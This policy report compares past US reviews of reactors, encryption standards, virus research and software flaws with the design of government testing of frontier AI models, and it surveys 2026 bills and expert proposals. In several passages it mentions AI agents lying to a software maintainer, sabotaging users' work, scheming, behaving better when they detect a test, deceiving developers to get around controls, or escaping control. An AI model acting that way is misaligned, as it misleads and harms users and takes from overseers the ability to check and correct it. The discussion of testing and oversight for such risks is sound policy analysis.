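Keeping results secret also makes other testers' work harder. The British researchers could estimate how fast models' hacking skills were growing because they had comparable scores for many models. A university or a small institute like Canada's can't extend such a series if it never sees the scores, and two governments may pay for the same test without knowing it.

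Perhaps the most serious drawback is that outsiders can't see which tests are missing. Protect Democracy's lawyers made this point about the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI and independent investigators had published long accounts of it within about six weeks, yet the people working on the problem couldn't find out whether the government's framework includes tests for such behaviour. In the invented example of 120 tester-days, outsiders couldn't tell a team that spent 40 days on misalignment from one that spent none.

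Secrecy is useful mostly for hiding particulars, such as the flaw, the attack and the test questions, while its harm comes largely from hiding the general outline. A government could keep most of the benefits and still publish the subjects it tests for, the number of models it has examined and how many it delayed. De Mooy proposes something close to this, and even the framework's critics in the coalition didn't ask for more detail than that about the classified tests. Sometimes the outline would itself reveal too much. For example, if a government testing only one new model announced a delay over biology, attackers would know which model to try.

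### Whether secrecy follows the home or the subject

Civilian bodies withhold cyber and biological findings much as a security agency would. The UK Institute did so as part of a science ministry, and the US Center withheld the encryption findings as part of a standards institute. The NSA, though an intelligence agency, put its name to public guidance on AI agents that act without instructions. If secrecy depends on the subject being tested, moving a tester to an intelligence agency would change little for hacking and pathogens, because the sensitive parts of those results are already withheld.

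But the subject of a test only partly explains who gets to see the results. Britain published Mythos Preview's hacking scores under the model's name, while the US Center reported American models' hacking scores only as an average. The Kimi K3 report treated Chinese and American models differently on the same page, for the same skill. Whose model it is and the terms on which the tester got it seem to matter at least as much as how dangerous the finding is.

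Politics can also override a host institution's usual practices. The Pentagon's testing office published reports on weapons for decades, until the Pentagon ended them in August 2026 without moving the office. The US Center received the order to pause while it was still part of NIST, an agency that exists largely to publish measurements.

The institutional home probably matters most for subjects that aren't dangerous to discuss. The UK Institute would publish a study of why a model lied to a software maintainer unless someone had a reason to withhold it. At the NSA, the same study would be secret by default if it used a classified network or benchmark. A journalist who suspected that the study existed could file a request with the UK Institute's parent department and expect at least a reasoned reply. The NSA could refuse the same request under its 1959 statute without showing that release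 would do any harm.

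## What happened in nuclear, cryptography, biology and software-flaw review

Governments reviewed dangerous technology long before they tested AI models. The American reviews of nuclear reactors, encryption standards, risky virus experiments and software security flaws have run long enough to show what happens when a review moves to a different institution. In each, an agency that judged the danger also had its own reasons to promote the technology, fund it or exploit its weaknesses.

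### Reactors under their promoter

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. In 1954 it told the agency to also encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency. They wrote as historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which exists because Congress split the AEC, so their evidence deserves more weight than their conclusion.

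In 1956 a group of utilities asked the AEC for permission to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts said it had too little information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, and one of them explained that waiting might delay a very important programme. They refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress's joint committee on atomic energy only in confidence.

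The next year Congress required the AEC to publish such reports and to hold a public hearing on every reactor. The joint committee's staff had considered creating separate agencies but advised against it because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people.

Ten years later, two of the breeder's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted without seriously threatening the public, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety*. The accident vindicated the experts less than it might seem, because the coolant was blocked by pieces of metal that the builders had added as a safety measure and that had broken loose.

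### The safety tests that kept slipping

By the mid-1960s utilities were ordering much larger reactors. Experts realised that if one of these lost its cooling water and the core melted, the building around it might not contain the radioactivity. Public safety then depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested in a real accident.

According to Idaho National Laboratory, the AEC began a $19.4 million programme in 1963 to build a reactor in Idaho and deliberately cut off its coolant. The project was called LOFT, for Loss-of-Fluid Test. The AEC's regulators needed results from such tests to judge applications, but they had no research budget of their own. Milton Shaw's division, which developed reactors, was also responsible for safety research.

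Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* says that officials withheld money Congress had appropriated for LOFT. Some people suspected Shaw of taking it for the breeder. Walker and Wellock confirm that the AEC diverted money from LOFT and other safety projects to breeder work, over the objections of its regulators and outside experts. The breeder's share of federal spending on energy research rose from 37% to 45% between 1969 and 1973, according to the physicist Thomas Cochran. He also cites an estimate that the true share was much higher, because the AEC had redirected many general safety programmes to the breeder's problems.

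In 1967 the contractor expected to begin testing emergency cooling on a working nuclear core in May 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC predicted that the tests would begin in late 1974. Smaller experiments went ahead using an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, steam pressure in the mock-up blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of that water ran out through the break that had caused the leak.

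The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't prove that the real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result secret, even from the joint committee. At the time, utilities wanted faster licensing and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. When the news came out, the agency had to hold 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling.

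All this fits Biber's prediction that agencies neglect goals whose progress is hard to measure. The AEC could count new reactors but not the accidents that research had prevented.

There were other causes too. *Reactor Safety* describes serious management failures at the contractor, Phillips Petroleum. The AEC also changed LOFT's purpose in 1967, from watching a meltdown to testing the systems meant to prevent one, which meant redesigning the reactor. Shaw sincerely believed that good engineering would prevent meltdowns and that studying how they progressed wasted money. Reactor manufacturers told the AEC much the same. Badly scanned minutes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's archive suggest that the president's budget office also doubted whether the government should pay for this research at all, now that a large industry existed.

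Some of the AEC's apparent neglect came from limits in its statute. The AEC refused to regulate the hot water that plants discharged into rivers, arguing that it had authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. An independent regulator working under the same law would have faced the same limit.

### Safety research after the split

Safety research began to recover before Congress restructured the AEC. Dixy Lee Ray, who became chair in 1973, moved the research from Shaw's division to a new one, and Shaw left. Funding improved immediately, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Endowment of Uranium*. Regulation's share of what the AEC spent on civilian reactors and their regulation had also been growing, from about 4% in fiscal 1969 to 14% in 1974.

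After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon wanted a new agency that could license plants faster. His wish for speed contributed as much to the split as critics' demand for an agency that wouldn't promote the nuclear power it regulated. Congress gave "more efficient management" as the purpose of the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. President Ford signed it on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development.

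The original bill would have required the regulator to borrow researchers from other agencies or hire contractors. A Senate committee insisted on giving the regulator its own research office, so for the first time the people who judged reactors could also decide which safety tests to pay for.

The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* puts the nuclear regulator's research budget at $52 million in fiscal 1975, $209 million in 1981 and about $108 million in 1986. Much of the rise was inflation. Applying the document's price adjustments for industry research to the first two figures gives roughly $98 million and $255 million in 1985 dollars. On that basis, the budget grew about two and a half times in six years and had fallen most of the way back by 1986.

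LOFT took the largest share of the money. It ran its first cooling test with a nuclear core in December 1978, 15 years after the programme began. The regulator's research still concentrated on a large pipe breaking, the accident that the AEC's experts had worried about. Three months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a small valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The regulator then moved money towards studying more complex accidents.

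Even in its new institutional home, the research had gaps. In 1986 the National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* found almost no research on human error in the regulator's budget at the time, seven years after human error had helped wreck a reactor. It also found that the research office was losing people with research experience. It partly blamed a merger with the office that wrote standards, whose staff had gradually taken over the management of research.

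The regulator never became fully independent of the developers' laboratories. The national laboratories received 86% of its research contracts in 1975 and 83% in 1986. The U.S. Code requires other federal agencies to provide research services to the regulator, but the regulator has to pay for them.

Walker and Wellock make the fairly modest claim that the split left the regulator's safety judgements less vulnerable to being overruled for the sake of development, and the record supports it. It is less clear that the split was needed to protect research money, because Ray had shown that a determined chair could do that inside the old agency. But a later chair could have reversed her decision, and after 1974 that would have taken an act of Congress.

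### The NSA and the Data Encryption Standard

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it benefits from both weak and strong encryption. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, wanted a cipher for the government's unclassified data. It had little expertise of its own and asked the NSA to evaluate a design from IBM. The result became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977.

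According to a declassified internal NSA history by Thomas Johnson, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every possible key, so cutting the key to 56 bits made the search 256 times shorter. Cutting it to 48 would have made the search 65,536 times shorter.

The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a machine costing $20 million could find a DES key in about a day. Few organisations other than intelligence agencies would have built one. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

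Critics also wrongly suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher's S-boxes, the tables it uses to scramble data, because nobody would explain how IBM had chosen them. Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. The attack easily broke several other ciphers of the time, but DES resisted it well.

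Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, explained why in 1994. The IBM team had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret to avoid revealing the technique to other countries. Johnson's history gives the NSA some of the credit for strengthening the tables, while Coppersmith's account gives most of it to IBM. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated in 1978, found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the tables, but hadn't tampered with the design.

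The NSA's two missions would explain this combination quite well. Ordinary criminals and most governments couldn't break DES, but an agency with a very large budget perhaps could. Error checking could also explain part of it, because the standard uses eight bits of a 64-bit key to check for errors, which leaves 56 for encryption. But that doesn't explain why the NSA tried to get a 48-bit key.

### A civilian home without enough cryptographers

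In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA's director a leading role in securing government computers, including those that held sensitive but unclassified information. Businesses and civil liberties groups objected to an intelligence agency having that much influence over civilian systems. Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the standards bureau responsible for setting security standards for unclassified federal systems and told it to draw on the NSA's technical advice.

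The law moved the authority to NIST, a civilian agency, but most of the experts stayed at the NSA, so NIST often had to rely on the NSA to tell it whether a design was sound. In 1989 the two agencies set up a joint working group with three members from each, and in 1991 NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures that the NSA had designed.

The harm from this became clear with a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption depends on secret numbers that nobody can guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of producing them. The NSA had promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, although it was much slower than the other three.

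The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. It is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. At each step the generator has a secret number *r*. It publishes most of the digits of *rQ* as its output and uses *rP* to make the next secret. Whoever chose the points could have done so in a way that gave them a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. They could then take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits to recover *rQ*, and calculate

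*e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*) = *rP*

With *rP* they would have the next secret, and could predict everything that the generator produced afterwards.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They showed that someone might have *e*, but didn't accuse anyone of having it. NIST left the generator in the standard for six more years. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it withdrew the generator in 2014. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director at the time, later called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after 2007, but he did not admit to a back door.

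NIST had neglected its own checking. Its outside advisers concluded in 2014 that it needed more cryptographers and had to be able to reject the NSA's advice. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA but not to follow its advice.

NIST had recently done much better, so its institutional home doesn't explain the Dual_EC_DRBG failure. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for DES. It accepted 15 designs, invited public attacks on them, and in 2000 chose one by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard and is still widely used. The NSA gave advice on that standard too, but hundreds of outsiders could check it. Outsiders also found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year of its publication, but NIST had no process that forced it to act on their findings.

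### Two bird flu papers and a reversed recommendation

In 2011 two teams reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects and also ran the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which reviewed the papers. The board could only advise. Its voting members came from outside the government, but NIH staff organised its meetings.

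In November 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. On 30 March 2012, after reviewing revised versions, it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH that its staff had arranged the March meeting to produce that outcome. He objected that the board had heard mainly from people with an interest in the research continuing. The NIH had paid for the work and so had reasons to want it published.

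But the NIH had also run the board in November, when the vote went the other way. Several things had changed since then. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air hadn't died of it, which many readers of the first version had misunderstood. Officials had given the board a classified briefing. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February had favoured publishing in full after a delay. Nobody had found a workable and legal way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Any of these could have changed a reasonable person's mind, and the six votes against Fouchier's paper suggest that the members were still thinking for themselves.

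The earlier and more serious failure was that nobody properly asked whether the experiments were too dangerous to publish until the teams had finished them and written them up. By then, censorship was almost the only option left. The day before the March vote, the government issued a policy that required funding agencies to look for such risks in the research they paid for.

In 2014 it went further and paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and related viruses more dangerous. When it lifted the pause in December 2017, it assigned review of the riskiest proposals to a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department. This formally took the review away from the funder, but the NIH and other funders still decided which proposals to send. Over the next five years the panel received only a handful. In January 2023 the Government Accountability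 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the standard for choosing them as vague.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, until the White House science office had written a replacement. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. The science office had 120 days to write the new policy and missed its deadline in early September 2025.

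Control moved from the funder towards its parent department, and then to the White House. The last move was driven largely by the political argument about whether Covid came from a laboratory, and little by any finding about which reviewers work best. It also shows a problem with abolishing a weak review before another is ready, since researchers had neither the old rules nor new ones to follow.

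### Flaws that governments keep

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer, which will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The US makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from about 2010. The public learned how it worked only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the documents.

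The White House published a fuller charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat, which passes it to the other members within one working day. They have five working days to say whether they want it disclosed or kept secret. If they disagree, they have another seven to reach consensus, and vote if they can't. A White House official chairs the board, and the members include the departments of Commerce, Energy, the Treasury and Homeland Security as well as the CIA. The NSA provides the secretariat and is also one of the agencies most likely to have found the flaw and to want to use it.

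A civilian department can argue only about flaws that reach the board, and the charter exempts some that agencies learn about under agreements with companies or foreign governments. The charter also leaves the Department of Health and Human Services off the board, although hospitals are among the most likely victims.

In the best-known failure in software-flaw review, the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Somebody stole the tool and published it in April 2017. In May, ransomware called WannaCry used it to spread around the world and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts.

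The secretariat's location is at most part of the explanation. Microsoft had released a fix in March, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many of the trusts hadn't installed it. Exploiting the flaw may also have produced valuable intelligence for years. An agency with no intelligence mission might never have found the flaw, though it would probably have disclosed it sooner if it had.

The 2017 charter changed the rules but left the secretariat in the same institution, so comparing decisions before and after it wouldn't isolate the effect of the secretariat's home. In the charter, the government also promised annual reports. In the one for 2023, it said it had disclosed 39 flaws, including ten it had decided in earlier years to keep secret. It didn't say how many it was still keeping secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it discloses.

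Britain keeps the process closer to the intelligence agency. GCHQ described it publicly in November 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including some from the National Cyber Security Centre, makes the first decision. Hard cases go to a more senior board, and the head of the Centre chairs the committee that oversees the process. Because the Centre is part of GCHQ, one agency represents both the case for disclosing a flaw and the case for keeping it secret. The official default is to disclose, and GCHQ must reconsider the flaws it keeps at least once a year. An outside commissioner, who also oversees surveillance, checks how GCHQ makes these decisions.

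Canada's counterpart is the Communications Security Establishment's Equities Management Framework. Like GCHQ, the agency both collects intelligence and defends networks, and it weighs those two aims against each other internally. Too little is public about its decisions to compare its record with the British or American one.

### What carries over to AI testing

The lesson about control of money and equipment applies best to AI testing. The AEC's regulators knew which tests they wanted and waited years for another division to run them. A government AI tester that has to borrow computing power, secure rooms or staff from an agency with other priorities could face the same delays. Moving it to a different parent agency wouldn't help much unless the move also gave it control of these resources.

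NIST's experience with the NSA is relevant because the two agencies now share the testing of AI models. NIST had legal authority over encryption standards and still published a flawed one, partly because it couldn't check the advice it received. It has less power over the classified cyber benchmark for AI, on which it can only advise. Letting outsiders attack the design worked as a remedy in cryptography. Testers could let outsiders attack a method for detecting sabotage by an AI agent, but not a classified list of hacking tasks.

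The biology panel sat above the funder, but others chose which cases it reviewed, and they sent it almost none. An AI tester could likewise have the best institutional home in government and still see only the models, or the versions of models, that someone else chose to send.

In AI, that someone is usually a private company, and here the comparisons start to fail. The AEC could refuse a licence, as its successor still can, and the NIH could withhold a grant. Both could demand information before anyone built or grew anything. The UK Institute and the US Center have no such power, so a law that moved one of them out of a department that promotes AI wouldn't have the effect that the 1974 split had on reactors, because the tester would still depend on the developer after becoming independent of the promoter.

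Deciding whether to disclose a software flaw also differs from deciding whether to share a model's test results. An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw on its own can hide it from the manufacturer. A developer that lends the government a model may discover the same problem the government finds, and can stop lending if it never hears the results. The comparison works better for open-weight models, which an agency can download and study without telling anyone.

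Virus papers also resemble open-weight models in that nobody can take either back after publication. A company can add a filter to a closed model or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, so a review after release is more useful for closed models than it was for the bird flu papers.

Time is a bigger problem for AI testing than it was for any of the older reviews. LOFT needed 15 years to run its main test, and the results were still useful because utilities were running the same kinds of reactor. Even a one-year test of an AI model would probably describe a product that its developer had already replaced. AI testers also have to consider whether a model has detected the test and is behaving better because of it, a problem the Idaho engineers did not have with their reactor.

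## What experts propose, and what their proposals assume

Few people who propose designs for government testing have tested a model for a government. Most are legislators, lawyers and policy researchers, who argue from legal texts, public reports and the events of 2026. Their judgement is weaker evidence than a record of tests, but it is still useful because some of these designs have not been tried on AI.

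Some of them also have a stake in which agency does the testing. The House Science Committee oversees NIST and has backed a bill to keep the tester there. Josh Gottheimer, who wants the NSA to review models, is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, according to *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). People who oversee an agency gain from its growth, though they may also know best what it can do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied in November against a select committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

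### A civilian tester with its own statute

Congress has not formally authorized the US Center, FedScoop notes, so a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to write it into law and keep it in NIST. The House Science Committee approved his bill, H.R. 9363, unanimously on 25 June.

The text prepared for that vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would let developers agree to classified or unclassified tests for risks to national or economic security. It lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but not misalignment or loss of control, though the word "including" leaves room for them. The Center would have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers, whereas the NSA's threshold is secret. The Center's director could also send findings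 straight to the National Security Council, which would address much of the White House's complaint about slow coordination with Commerce.

Supporters assume that a statute would protect the Center's work as well as its existence, but the bill's text only partly supports this. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director. Publication would be optional, and the Center would need a developer's consent to release anything the developer had shared. Officials could therefore have ordered June's pause in public reports even if this bill had been law. The whole section would expire after five years.

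Funding is also uncertain. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice what the Center gets now. Obernolte called his own figure insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it and admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

A tester established by law but without the power to compel developers can still test only what they choose to share. The bill tries to make sharing safe by barring every level of government from using what a company shares to regulate that company. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, instead wants the Center to lead the development of mandatory requirements and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office elsewhere in Commerce, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet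 AI models*. Keeping enforcement separate might let testers stay on good terms with the companies, though developers would presumably know that the findings went to the enforcement office.

### Ball and Frazier's case for the tools that exist

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier doubt that any new law is necessary. Ball worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025 and is now at the Mercatus Center, and Frazier is a law scholar at the Abundance Institute. Both organisations generally favour light regulation. They published their plan, *Kicking the Tires*, in May 2026, a month before the executive order.

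Under the plan, a developer would lend a model to the US Center two or three weeks before releasing it. If tests showed that the model would expose hospitals, towns or companies to attack, the Center would tell CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. CISA's director would then decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, the agency could draw on its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help possible victims find weaknesses, hunt for intruders and protect their networks. Most of the other proposals neglect how test results would be acted on.

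The plan assumes that developers will agree to testing, which Ball and Frazier call the biggest "if". They expect companies to agree because they would fear the headlines if they skipped the test and an attack followed. After considering the Defense Production Act and two other statutes, Ball and Frazier also thought the president probably couldn't compel testing. The three statutes didn't include export controls, which the Commerce Department used five weeks later to force two models off the market. This showed that the government had more leverage over developers than Ball and Frazier had accounted for, although it wasn't a testing mandate.

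The plan's subject matter is a more serious limit. CISA's fund pays for cyber defence, so the plan provides no way to act on a finding that a model sabotages its user's work. The plan also relies on the Center using publicly disclosed evaluations, but in June officials told it to pause its public reports. Ball and Frazier could reply that the tools were adequate and the administration chose not to use them. That's fair, but it also strengthens the case for a statute that makes some of those choices harder to reverse.

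### The NSA in the lead, by law

On the day Trump signed the executive order, Gottheimer objected that its voluntary approach "lacks real teeth". On 18 September he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the act would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would examine whether people could use the models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

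Compulsion would deal with developers who refuse to cooperate, which no voluntary scheme can do. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the same argument for cyber risk alone. The essay's author works for Mike Posner, whose centre at New York University had already proposed reviewing AI models as the government reviews drugs, so its support for compulsion is unsurprising. Its more original point is that a legal threshold can rest on the results of cyber tests, because a software flaw either exists or doesn't, and the model either exploits it or fails. The essay describes tests for help with bioweapons as much more contested.

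Biber's theory suggests that starting with a law that requires only the easily measured tests would give agencies another reason to neglect the rest. Congress could add other risks once the tests for them improved. But the British exercises in October produced usable numbers on unsanctioned attacks, so difficulty of measurement is already a weaker excuse for leaving out misalignment than it was a year ago. Gottheimer's bill is broader than the essay's proposal, though it lists only forms of misuse.

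Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy and advises international bodies on AI, objects to the choice of the NSA itself. In Tech Policy Press, she contrasts its role with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and outsiders can eventually review the records. She also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. She prefers a public evaluation standard built around the US Center. Her organisation campaigns for rights and accountability. She bases her argument on the NSA's legal role and culture, not on knowledge of how well it tests.

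Supporters can reply that a government could publish the procedure and keep the questions secret. De Mooy, a policy consultant, suggests that such a procedure would need a maximum review period, a fixed list of possible outcomes, written reasons and an appeal to a different authority. When the review period ended, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. The deadline would protect companies from endless delay, but it would also favour quick tests, since a search for rare misbehaviour over long runs might not finish in time.

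### Civilian testers with classified partners

A civilian body could run unclassified tests itself and pass classified work to agencies with clearances. Senator Ted Budd asked for something close to this in June. His position assumes that the security agencies will share enough information for the civilian body to judge a model properly. NIST's history with the NSA on encryption is a reason to doubt that they will.

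U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would avoid the handover by using a civilian department that has its own classified laboratories. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make testing at the Energy Department compulsory. It covers misuse by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure, loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. No other bill described here assigns those last two risks so clearly to a government tester.

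The bill would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The energy secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That would stop a secretary from quietly narrowing the programme, but it would also make it hard to include a model below the threshold that turned out to be dangerous. The Energy Department grew partly out of the development side of the old Atomic Energy Commission, which is a reason to give the testers their own budget, though not a reason to disqualify the department.

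Britain has had a version of this design since its testers began working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the arrangement as soon as ministers announced it in February 2025. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of the UK Institute investigating the risks of military AI, such as weak cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive training data, but worried that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear these systems before they were ready. AI Now wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

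AI Now is a research institute that often criticises large AI companies, and the statement was a prediction made before anyone could see how the partnership worked. The UK Institute's published work since then is partial evidence against it. The Institute has embarrassed developers more than once, and its research on misalignment has grown. But its publications mostly concern models in general use, while Khlaaf was warning about what the armed forces adopt. Any tests for military use would probably stay secret, so outsiders can't say whether the warning has come true. The Institute would also be hard to insulate from industry while it depends on developers' goodwill for access to models, a gap in its powers that the Commons business committee has pointed out.

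Canada's plan to explore coordinated evaluations with Britain could be an inexpensive way to learn about unreleased models, but it assumes that Britain has access to them and is allowed to share what it finds. During September's interruption, a Canadian tester relying on Britain would have lost access too.

### Assessors between the developer and the agency

Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres. These organisations are outside the civil service and work for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and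 a centre run by MITRE.

The Defense Department would designate some of these centres as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use. NIST, consulting the NSA and CISA, would separately publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get models early.

Liu accepts that another layer would take time and money, but replies that the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This reply is convincing about money but less so about time, because a centre that took two weeks over its assessment would use almost half of the 30 days, even with staff already available.

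The plan's central assumption is that an assessor is independent if it takes no money from developers. The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres have no commercial stake in whether a model gets the label. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and a centre might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the NSA had misjudged a model. Even so, a second assessment would leave a record that an inspector or a congressional committee could compare with the first. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department, which would reduce this problem. The new centre could recruit from the same pools as industry. The federation, a policy research organisation, clearly likes this kind of institution, and neither proposal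 is based on a trial with AI models.

The alternative is to use private assessors. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed from an earlier draft, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license and oversee independent verifiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing and would have more work if the bill passed, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

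A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the commerce secretary could appoint this powerful official without Senate confirmation. The bill also never mentions the US Center, although the earlier draft would have given the Center's director most of the new official's responsibilities. So the government could have one office that licenses testers and another that tests, with no stated connection between them.

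Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would require outside evaluators on a Commerce Department register to examine frontier models and give notice of any imminent danger within 72 hours. To block a model, Commerce would have to show in court a foreseeable and imminent danger that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic knows more about testing frontier models than almost anyone else proposing a law, but it would also be subject to the law it proposes. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and the company said it would reconsider the thresholds.

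Some practical evidence supports using private assessors. Staff from METR and Redwood Research gained inside access to OpenAI within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face and published their findings on the agents' behaviour. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators embedded access to their systems that month. But companies can withdraw such promises, and neither a private assessor nor its staff would normally see classified threat reports.

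### A unit beside the president or prime minister

Officials have made most of the public case for testing close to the head of government. They want findings to reach the people who can act on them, and one office that can settle disputes between departments. Britain has adopted this design for its Institute, and the White House has planned something similar.

The British experience gives the idea a little support. A day after the UK Institute's directors sent their warning, Burnham read parts of it to MPs, but he might have done the same with a letter from a science ministry.

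Putting testers in the leader's office assumes that the leader wants to hear bad news and will continue to. In September, Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", promised on the 19th not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and signed the safety accord with the industry's leaders on the 29th. A tester in his office could have had two quite different sets of priorities that month. Supporters can fairly reply that distance from the president gave the US Center little protection, since Lutnick redirected it while it was inside NIST. A statute that fixed what the testers study and their right to publish would probably help more than distance, but no bill described here would put such a unit in the White House.

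### Bills that expire in January

| Bill | Who would test or assess | Risks named | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | US Center, in NIST | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Approved by House Science Committee, 25 June 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | US Center would set voluntary standards and benchmarks | None in the published summary | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, 26 February 2026 |
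| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | Introduced 18 September 2026 |
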